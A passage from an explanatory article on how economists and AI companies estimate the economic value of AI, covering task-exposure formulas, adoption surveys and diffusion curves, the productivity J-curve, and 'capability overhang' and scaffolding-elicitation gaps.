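| Adjusted for bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Adjusted for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks easy to swap (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The first row is not an independent replication. With a million conversations, the researchers had to decide how rare a task could be and still count, and they chose the cutoff that reproduced the 1.8. When they counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate was about 5 points a year. This choice, which gets one footnote, changes the estimate more than reliability and bottlenecks combined.

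### Two figures in trillions

The best-known estimates come from banks and consultancies, and they are harder to break down. In 2023 Goldman Sachs put the potential gain at 7 percent of global GDP, or almost $7 trillion a year. The bank estimated that AI could take over about 18 percent of the world's work. With a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives 7 percent only if the saving on all of that work is about 65 percent. This is a rough translation because the bank also counted displaced workers moving into new jobs, which the formula leaves out. But it shows that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, including that nearly every automatable task is worth automating.

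McKinsey's 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI* starts from uses instead of tasks. It lists 63 ways for companies to use generative AI, such as answering customers or writing code, and estimates the saving from each as a share of company spending on that function. The range is 30 to 45 percent for customer service and 20 to 45 percent for software engineering. The total for all 63 uses is $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. A second calculation, which includes those uses, covers time saved across all knowledge work and gives $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The largest figure, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion, adds older kinds of AI such as forecasting software.

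Adding the first two ranges counts the same hours twice. McKinsey's researchers avoided this, but the mistake is easy to make with a list of use cases from several suppliers. If a chatbot handles 40 percent of a support team's calls and another tool saves 30 percent of the time on each call, the team saves 58 percent of its time, not 70 percent, because the second tool only helps with the remaining calls (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58). With enough use cases, adding the percentages would give a total saving greater than the hours the team works.

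### The Productivity Institute's 0.5 to 0.7 points

According to the British estimate, closing the "AI ambition gap" would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, but the estimate has no end date. The extra growth would stop once the gap closed, so the total gain depends on how long that takes. Output would end up 5 to 7 percent higher if it took ten years, but only about half that if it took five.

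The Productivity Institute drew on studies from around the world and interviews with experts. Its examples include a 14 percent gain in customer support and 40 percent faster writing, the same two results that Acemoglu averaged to get 27 percent. To match the institute's estimate with that saving over ten years, AI would have to affect 31 to 43 percent of all British work if the institute means total factor productivity, or 19 to 26 percent if it means output per worker. Both ranges are far above Acemoglu's 4.6 percent and around Aghion and Bunel's 30 percent.

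That is harder to reach because, as the institute itself reports, gains shrink at each step from the task to the job, the organisation and the economy. If half the saving is lost over those steps, the share of work has to double, to between 37 and 86 percent. Only 46 percent of organisations have got past pilot projects, and only 6 percent of firms get 5 percent or more of their profits from AI.

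Two other British figures are useful for comparison. According to McKinsey, the sectors most exposed to AI contributed about 0.2 percentage points to UK productivity growth over a year, from all causes, not just AI. BCG (2026) estimates that broad use of off-the-shelf tools could add about 0.3 points a year. The institute's higher figure may be reasonable if redesigning whole workflows adds as much as the tools do. In that case, some of the gain would come from better management, and an estimate of AI's value should subtract the cost of the redesign.

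### Mistakes that change the answer

The most common mistake is to read a total as a yearly rate. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned that Acemoglu's 0.71 percent was for the whole decade, or 0.07 percent a year, and added that 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. Another mistake is to treat a temporary rise in growth as permanent. Anthropic's 1.8 points a year is a one-time rise in the level of productivity spread over ten years, so the extra growth ends after year ten.

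Money figures can mislead in the same way. BCG says that its estimate of 0.3 points of extra growth a year could add around £400 billion to UK GDP "over a decade". Britain's GDP is about £3 trillion, so ten years of extra growth at that rate would raise annual output by about £90 billion. The £400 billion must therefore be the sum of ten years' gains, and a chart that put it next to an annual figure such as Goldman Sachs's $7 trillion would be misleading.

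Some estimators also count every hour saved as an hour of output. Danish records of earnings and working hours are a useful check on this assumption. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study of these records that found chatbots had only small effects on both, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effects at under 1 percent. Workers may have spent the saved time on better work, on more checking or on nothing much. To allow for this, an estimator can multiply the saving by the share of freed hours that goes into work someone pays for, and show the result for several values of that share.

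McKinsey's $2.9 trillion leaves out software and checking costs, and estimates made with this formula tend to omit them too, because it has no separate term for them. The share worth automating only removes tasks where those costs cancel the whole saving. An estimator who starts from time saved therefore has to subtract them from the cost saving on the remaining tasks.

Estimates of what AI could add to the economy can be repeated as forecasts of what it will add. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, writes that AI "will increase" global GDP by 7 percent according to Goldman Sachs, and offers McKinsey's $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion as an alternative forecast. Both figures were estimates of potential, and much of McKinsey's does not come from generative AI. Tamkin and McCrory say that their estimate "isn't a prediction", partly because it leaves out how fast people will adopt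 the tools.

### The case that the formula gives too little

Several economists think the formula is too pessimistic even when estimators use it properly. They argue partly that AI keeps improving, while the saving in the formula usually comes from the model the researchers tested. Merali (2025) measured this improvement in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some with one of 13 AI models and some without AI. With AI, they earned 81 percent more per minute at a fixed rate per task. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8 percent.

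Merali extended that trend five years, to the middle of the decade, and got a productivity gain of 175 percent per task. Using this figure instead of 27 percent in Acemoglu's formula, and assuming that every exposed task is worth automating, gives a total gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

The argument about improving models is good, but the 20 percent depends on the unit used to measure productivity gains. A 175 percent rise in output per hour is a 64 percent cut in time, or 1.01 in logarithms. Using the logarithm, as Anthropic does, lowers the total to 11.5 percent. Restoring the assumption that only 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating lowers it to 2.6 percent, still about four times Acemoglu's result. The 23 percent may well be too low now that running a model costs so little compared with a professional's salary, but assuming 100 percent ignores the cost of checking,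 of legal responsibility and of fitting AI into how a firm works.

The same experiment suggests that trials with human workers may miss some of AI's untapped potential. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7. People using AI scored about 4.3, whichever model they had, because they often made good drafts worse. But AI helped much less with tasks that involved several steps and outside tools, although Merali gave participants only a simple chat window, and today's agents can do far more. An updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but that companies were still slow to use AI in production.

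Another argument is that the formula covers only part of what AI does. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, points out that Acemoglu himself lists four ways AI can raise productivity, but his estimate includes only two, automating tasks and helping people do them. It leaves out improving the machines that already do automated work and creating new kinds of work. Tamkin and McCrory make the related point that electricity and computers brought the largest gains when firms reorganised around them instead of just speeding up old tasks.

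Research is the biggest omission from these estimates. If AI helps scientists find new ideas faster, the gains could continue long after every existing task has become cheaper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes both sides of the debate over how large those gains could be. Some economists expect the hardest steps of research to become bottlenecks that limit the gain, just as visits limit the home inspector. Others have built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

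Estimators who find these arguments convincing can account for improving models by using a different cost saving for each year. They can put faster research in a separate scenario with its own assumptions, because none of the formula's four numbers measures it. This is better than raising the cost saving until the total feels right, which hides the reason for the change and makes it impossible to check afterwards.

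## Projecting how fast adoption will spread

Multiplying exposure by savings gives the total gain but not when it will arrive. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year depends on everyone adopting AI within ten years. If adoption took twenty years, the same total would come to about 0.9 points a year. Estimators usually project the timing by fitting a diffusion curve, a formula for how use of something new spreads.

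### Two formulas

The most common one is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology in year t, and K is the share that will use it once it has stopped spreading. The growth rate is r. While few people use the technology, their number multiplies by exp(r) each year, so it slightly more than doubles when r is 0.8. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half of K. Growth is fastest then and slows afterwards because fewer people are left to adopt the technology.

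The logistic curve describes people copying one another, so it can't explain where the first users come from. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model that can:

new adopters per year = (p + q × A / K) × (K − A)

In Bass's model, K − A is the share that will eventually adopt but hasn't yet. Each year a fraction p of this group adopts independently of others, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. A further fraction, q × A / K, adopts because others have, and this fraction grows as users become more common. Suppose K is 60 percent, p is 0.02 and q is 0.5. At the start, adoption grows by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 percentage points a year. Once 30 percent have adopted, it grows by (0.02 + 0.25) × 30 = 8.1 points a year. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, with q in place of r.

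### Why early data can't fix the final level

Suppose 5 percent of firms use a new tool today, and two logistic curves project its adoption. Both have a growth rate, r, of 0.8 a year, but one levels off at 30 percent of firms and the other at 90 percent.

| | K = 30%, t0 = 2 | K = 90%, t0 = 3.53 |
|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Now | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Next year | 9.3% | 10.5% |
| In five years | 27.5% | 68.8% |

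No survey taken so far could distinguish the two curves, and it would be hard even with next year's. When adoption is far below the ceiling K, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula hardly matters, and the curve is roughly K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(r × t). Early data can determine r and the product K × exp(−r × t0), but many pairs of K and t0 give the same product. Tripling K has almost no visible effect on the early curve if the midpoint t0 is also about a year and a half later.

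Subtracting current use from the final level, K, gives 25 points of untapped adoption on one curve and 85 on the other, although both curves come from the same history. An estimate of potential from an early curve therefore mostly reflects the K the forecaster assumed. Statistical software will still report a best-fitting K, which makes the assumption look like a finding.

Adoption data give little information about K, the curve's ceiling, until growth slows. Before then, K has to come from another source, such as ratings of what AI can do, and the curve adds only the timing. McKinsey's estimate works roughly this way. An estimator with no firm basis for K should publish results for several values of it.

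Borrowing r from another technology is also risky. In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR notes that smartphones reached 80 percent of Americans in seven years, while enterprise resource planning software, which links a company's accounts, stock and orders, took 33 years to reach 57 percent of US firms.

### What counts as adoption

Even the estimate of today's level, the A in the formula, depends heavily on who answers the question. The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey. Every two weeks it asks 200,000 businesses, out of a sample of 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Only about 20,000 reply, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the national results alongside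 those for health care.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey workers instead. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives their question as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The latest results are in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Gallup also surveys employees, and Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports its February results.

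Other figures come from company executives. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys American executives and weights each firm by its number of employees. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares McKinsey's global survey of 1,719 respondents with records from the business payments company Ramp.

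| Measure | Who it covers | What counts as use | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | 40.5%, August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | Any use; a few times a week or more; daily | 50%; 28%; 13%, February 2026 |
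| Ramp | US businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | US workforce | Working at a firm that has adopted AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| McKinsey | Organisations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |

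Much of the difference between adoption estimates comes from whether they count firms or workers. If nine firms have ten workers each and no AI, and a tenth has 910 workers, a third of whom use it, then 10 percent of firms use AI, 30 percent of workers use it, and 91 percent of workers have an employer that uses it. In the actual US economy, by Allen's figures, fewer than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56 percent of the workforce and are the heaviest users of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

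FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's records cover only its customers, who may not resemble American businesses in general. The records also miss free tools and count a firm as a user even if nobody opens the subscription it pays for. Usage records from AI companies have a similar bias, since their users aren't a representative sample of the workforce, as Yin and Ogut point out.

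The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, notes that by this definition the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and reported use almost doubled between surveys. In manufacturing it rose by 159 percent, presumably because a factory that used AI only in its office could now answer yes.

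The old wording also produced a false ceiling. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo that showed AI adoption trending down at large companies. Use among firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. A logistic curve fitted at that point would have put the ceiling, K, near 14 percent. Under the broader question, use at these firms was around 30 percent by February 2026 and 40.7 percent by early October. The new wording can explain the jump to 30 percent, but not the ten-point rise after it.

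In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". So far the change seems to have made little difference to the results. The national reading was 24.6 percent before it, and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the two surveys after it.

Adoption rates don't measure how much work is done with AI. According to Harvard University's tracker, 40.5 percent of workers use generative AI for their jobs, but only for 5.3 percent of all work hours, and they report savings equal to 2.1 percent of hours. If AI's potential is estimated in work hours, adoption should be measured in hours too. McKinsey's projection of 27 percent of hours automated by 2030 is best compared with the 2.1 percent of hours saved, though the match is imperfect because McKinsey counts robots and older software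 and the survey relies on workers' own guesses.

### Fitting a curve to the Census series

The readings from November 2025 to early October 2026 all use the same wording, so they are about the best available data for fitting a curve. Use rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent over that period. A logistic curve with a ceiling (K) of 40 percent passes through the first and last readings if the growth rate (r) is 0.84 a year, and so does one with a ceiling of 100 percent if the rate is 0.50. By October 2031, the first curve reaches about 40 percent and the second about 80 percent.

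Adoption grew almost twice as fast in the second half of that period as in the first, which slightly favours the higher curve. But the survey is noisy, and measured adoption fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two surveys early in the year. The curves predict 31.5 and 35.1 percent for October 2027, and the Census Bureau should be able to distinguish between them if the survey question doesn't change again.

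The logistic curve and Bass's model also assume that people who start using a technology keep using it, so neither can produce a dip in adoption. The share of workers using generative AI dipped in late 2024 before recovering. It was 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40.5 percent in August, a difference that may be due to noise, a summer effect, or some people having stopped.

The ceiling K and growth rate r also depend on where the technology is used. *AI Use in the Real World* (Nielsen, 2026) summarises a working paper that found 43 percent of US workers using generative AI in early 2026, against an average of 32 percent in six European countries. Among workers without formal AI training, 47 percent used it if their employer encouraged them to and 10 percent if not. Some of the gap between these two groups must arise because managers encourage AI where it is useful. Still, a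 curve fitted to US data would probably overestimate adoption in Italy.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so anyone can later compare their forecasts with actual use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, does this for 2023 to 2026. On average, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Adoption was slower than businesses expected at first, then faster, and then close to what they expected.

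The table combines their 2023 result, as reported by TechInformed, with three other sets of expectations. The outcomes for the last two are the two-week readings that Kent Applied tabulated.

| When businesses answered | What they expected six months later | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI up by more than a quarter | Up 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | In line with expectations |
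| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | About 21% |
| April to early May 2026 | At most 23% | 24.2% to 25.0% |

The 22 percent forecast comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. It was decent, missing by one point, while assuming no change from 18 percent would have missed by three. The most recent expectations, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), were too low. In the previous round, finance and professional services firms had also underestimated the growth in their own AI use.

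An average error of 2 points is large relative to adoption in the early years, when fewer than 5 percent of firms used AI. These forecasts are also easy, because a business has some control over whether it will be using AI in six months. The curves that end at 30 and 90 percent differ by only 1.2 points after a year, so a forecaster could be this accurate every time without knowing which curve adoption was following.

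Longer-range forecasts are more useful for judging AI's potential, but they take longer to check. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years, a forecast that can't be checked until around the end of 2028.

### When use rises and productivity doesn't

An adoption forecast can be right even if the expected economic gains don't appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to reach a consensus on this puzzle, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026).

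The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in 1990, based on the electric motor. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the turn of the century electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who switched often replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts, so machines still had to stand wherever the shafts ran. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Rebuilding this way meant scrapping buildings and equipment that still worked, and few owners were eager to do it.

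Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain this kind of delay with a theory they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. The firm moves five of them from their usual work to redesigning its processes around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Output per worker is down 5 percent, although the five have built something valuable that the national accounts mostly don't record. Later the same 100 workers sell $11 million of goods a year. The statistics then show a large gain, but part of it is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. So measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high afterwards.

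In that model, the early dip is partly measurement error, but firms can suffer real losses too. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which used Census data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, found that AI harmed productivity and profits in the short run and that gains came later. Factories that adopted it held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. The paper studied industrial AI from before ChatGPT, so the dip may be a different size for chatbots or agents.

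Recent evidence on generative AI would fit the bottom of a J-curve. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. However, the working paper that Nielsen summarises found that industries with 10 points more adoption had 2 to 5 points more cumulative productivity growth. Nielsen takes this as proof that AI pays off, but it is a correlation, and industries that were already growing quickly may have bought AI sooner.

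The J-curve is a poor defence of a large estimate because it can fit any result. A fall in productivity can be read as the dip, no change as a sign that firms are still reorganising, and a rise as the arrival of the gains. A technology that was never going to raise productivity would look the same in its early years. People also tend to choose electricity and computers for comparison, two technologies whose gains did eventually arrive.

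Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Firms that wanted to expand their range of products tended to be in industries where productivity then grew faster. Wanting to automate labour was not significantly linked to a fall in labour's contribution to growth. They conclude that structural change may still be at the planning stage and does not yet show in the data. That could well be true, although firms that adopted AI by 2018 have already had a long time to plan.

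Readers can check a predicted lag once the estimator gives its length and starting date. Measured from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a lag as long as the one for computers would end in about 2035, and one as long as electricity's in about 2062. If an estimator mentions both lags without choosing one, nobody can show the forecast is wrong until about 2062.

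## Capability overhang: comparing what models can do with how they are used

Diffusion curves project how many people will use AI. Another way to argue that a lot of value remains is to compare what today's models can do with what people get out of them. AI companies call the difference a capability overhang, but writers use that phrase, and the similar "compute overhang", for three different claims:

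1. People use only a small part of what models can do (a usage gap).
2. Models can do more than anyone has got them to do in tests (an elicitation gap).
3. So much computing power already exists that AI could improve very suddenly (a hardware overhang).

A usage gap, an elicitation gap and a hardware overhang can each exist without the others. A firm whose staff use a chatbot only to tidy up emails has a usage gap even if testers have measured the model perfectly. The usage gap is the estimated ceiling minus realised value, while an elicitation gap means that the estimated ceiling is too low. A hardware overhang concerns systems nobody has built yet, so it doesn't belong in a figure for what AI could do today.

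### OpenAI's heaviest users

In January 2026 OpenAI defined the overhang in three ways within a few days. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value people capture from it. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Osborne, presenting that report to governments, described a gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Only Osborne's definition compares users with one another, and OpenAI's main figures measure this gap between users.

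The company counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It looked only at ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month for the same access. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber and almost three times as many per message, so the heavier user also sent more than twice as many messages.

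Inferring unused value from this ratio requires assuming that extra reasoning tokens lead to more valuable work, that the median user has work that would benefit from them, and that the heavy user's consumption is a reasonable guide to what AI could do for everyone else.

The ratio itself supports none of these, because it measures how spread out users are. Suppose that tokens per user follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The 95th percentile is then 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so:

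exp(1.645 × σ) = 7, which gives σ = ln 7 / 1.645 ≈ 1.18

This calculation does not depend on what AI can do. If every user doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven. If heavy users cut back until everyone used ChatGPT equally little, the ratio would fall to one, and the overhang would appear to be gone even though people were using ChatGPT less.

The ratio also overstates how much total use could grow. In that lognormal distribution, the top 5 percent of users consume about a third of all tokens. If everyone else consumed as much as a user at the 95th percentile does now, total consumption would be about 3.6 times today's, not seven times.

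Tokens are a poor measure of work done, too. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. The paper studied coding agents, not ChatGPT conversations, but it shows that using far more tokens can produce about the same result.

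OpenAI admits in a footnote that its proxy doesn't measure the true ceiling of model capability, unlike tests such as GDPval, which gives models professional tasks. It also warns that Plus subscribers may be unusually keen users in countries where $20 is a larger share of income, which could explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning. OpenAI argues that its figures are still conservative because they leave out the most advanced users. Adding them would widen the spread, but it wouldn't show that the median user is missing out on anything.

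*AI for self empowerment* omits the caveats and states that power users can produce more economically valuable work because they use AI more. The closest thing to evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Workers whose jobs suit AI probably use more of its features and also save more time, so the correlation could exist even if light users had little to gain from heavier use.

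The German technology site heise online makes similar criticisms in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*. It points out that the figures don't establish a causal link with productivity, that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models, and that OpenAI would benefit from heavier use. It also questions the statistic that 19 percent of paying business customers have never used ChatGPT's data analysis, since some of them may have no data to analyse. OpenAI is open about its commercial interest. Simo's *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* sets out how the company plans to reduce the overhang through its products.

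OpenAI could settle much of this with an experiment: pick light users at random, teach half of them to use the advanced features and compare everyone's work a few months later. If the trained group used far more tokens but got no more done, that would count strongly against the claim of unused value. The report relies instead on usage counts and customer stories, such as one about a Dutch doctor who saves an estimated third of her time.

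### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic's measure at least includes a ceiling. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, took the 2023 task ratings and checked which of the feasible tasks people were using Claude for at work. Mouchel and colleagues write out the score for each task as a product:

observed exposure = (at least 100 work-related uses) × (rated E1 or E2) × automation weight

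The first two terms are each 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The automation weight is 1 if people hand the whole task to Claude, 0.5 if they use it as a helper, and a value in between if they do both. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

The letting agent's five tasks take equal time. Writing listings is E1, two lookup tasks are E2, and showing flats and checking boilers are E0. If Anthropic sees enough people using Claude to help write listings, but too few using it for her other tasks, her observed exposure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. AI could speed up three of her five tasks, so the ceiling is 0.6 and the gap is 50 percentage points.

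In computer and mathematical occupations, the ceiling is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory call the 94 percent a beta score, which normally gives E2 tasks half credit. But a beta of 94 percent would require E1 tasks to take up at least 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4 classified only about 15 percent of all tasks as E1. The figure probably gives E2 tasks full credit, which also fits the chart's description of it as the share of tasks that models could perform.

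With full credit, the gap can never be negative, because a task scores above zero only if the 2023 ratings count it as feasible, and no task can score more than 1. (With half credit, an E2 task that people fully automated would score 1 against a ceiling of 0.5.) The data can therefore show that the ceiling is too high or that use is low, but not that the ceiling is too low. If Claude turned out to be a great help to letting agents with boiler checks, which are rated E0, neither figure would change. Leaving out E0 tasks discards little for now, since they account for only 3 percent of Claude use.

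The half weight for helping matters more. If computing workers used Claude as a helper on every feasible task, observed exposure would be 47 percent, and half of the ceiling would still appear unused. The reported 33 percent could mean that people fully automate tasks taking up 33 percent of working time, or that they use Claude as a helper on tasks taking up 66 percent. If any use counted in full, the gap would be between 28 and 61 points. The half weight makes sense for Anthropic's purpose of tracking the risk of job losses. But anyone estimating untapped potential should remove it, because Claude may already provide most of the value on a task when it only helps.

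The threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, which implies about four million records. If Anthropic collected twice as many records and kept the same threshold, more tasks would pass it even if nobody worked differently. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge judgement calls at every step, but report that other reasonable choices hardly change the ranking of occupations. That supports the ranking, but the size of the gap between capability and use depends on the level of measured use.

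Claude's records also understate how much people use AI because they leave out work done with other companies' products. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks Mouchel and colleagues could match had any observed exposure. The understatement is probably larger in some occupations than others. Yin and Ogut found that computer and mathematical jobs account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4 percent of US employment, while food preparation jobs account for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment.

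This limit is easy to miss in press coverage. Fortune (2026) reported that "actual AI adoption" is a fraction of what AI tools could feasibly do, though it explained that the researchers had measured adoption through Claude. The data are also about a year old, from August and November 2025. Massenkoff and McCrory say their method can include usage records from other sources, and adding other companies' records could only narrow the gap.

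Low use may come from legal and practical barriers or from weaknesses in the models, and usage records can't show which. If the models are the reason, the ceiling is too high. The most useful check would be to take a random sample of tasks that were rated feasible but aren't done with AI, and have people who do those jobs try them with it. If AI didn't halve the time for most of the tasks, much of the 61-point gap would come from errors in the ratings.

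### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may score badly in a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, no tools or too little time to work. An elicitation gap adds to AI's untapped potential only if a better set-up improves the same model's performance, the gain carries over from the test to paid work, and the products people already use don't include that gain.

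*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews early evidence on five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, scaffolding (also called a harness), choosing the best of several answers, and extra training on better data. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a maths test without a calculator and 55 percent with one. If it would need five times the training compute to score 55 percent without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

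Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests and needed no extra training, though it made each answer about ten times as expensive. Teaching a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools let it beat GPT-3 in tests of facts and maths, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

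A gain of 5 doesn't mean five times as much useful work. It often applies to a single kind of task, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any one figure because they took the data from other people's papers. They also didn't know how large the combined gain from several improvements would be. Commercial chatbots now search the web and reason step by step, so adding the gains from those techniques to a current model's abilities would count them twice.

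More recent work has tested several set-ups on the same model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a large early gap that Pimpale and colleagues found between weak and strong elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared basic scaffolds with the best that outsiders had built and found the biggest difference in late 2024. The evaluator METR (2026) checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had designed for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing.

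Starace registered predictions and then ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting.

| Test | Models | Set-ups compared | Difference in results |
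|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, software bugs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Weak and strong elicitation | 33% and 62.2% solved |
| AISI, software bugs | Best models of late 2024 | Basic and best outside scaffold | Success almost 40% higher |
| METR, time horizon | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | General scaffolds and the companies' own | Not significant |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | Two models | Several coding harnesses | 0 to 8 points |
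| Starace, harder GAIA questions | Five models from three companies | Three scaffolds | 6 to 20 points, and up to 28 without runs hit by a software fault |

The size of the gap depends a lot on how good the weaker set-up was. METR started from scaffolds that already worked well, and Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7 percent of METR's resampled results, about what chance would produce. AISI saw signs that the gap between basic and advanced scaffolds was narrowing, but couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

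Starace's largest gaps should be read with some caution. The simple loop had different tools from the other scaffolds, and the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made a written plan unusually helpful. Noise would also create some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, even if the scaffolds were equally good.

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, and the data didn't support this. But *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones and found that the gains shrank as the weaker model improved. The two results may be compatible. On GAIA's easier questions, the top models had small gaps once Starace removed the faulty runs. On the harder questions, where they still made many mistakes, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of any model. A good scaffold helps when a model is failing at something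 it can nearly do, so the gain depends on how hard the task is for that model.

Testers can also stop a model too early. AISI found that models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On software tasks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success by about 25 percent, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also concludes that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. METR, however, saw almost no change when it raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

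Whether the extra capability is worth using depends on its price. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, 30 million tokens cost $150, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. But spending $50 on ten million tokens for a job that takes a person ten minutes would be wasteful. An estimator who uses results from tests with large token budgets should subtract the cost of those tokens from the value of the work.

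Estimates that start from task ratings can also count some of the gain from scaffolding twice if they add a further percentage for better scaffolding. An E2 rating already assumes extra software built around the model, so a ceiling that gives E2 tasks full credit includes part of that gain.

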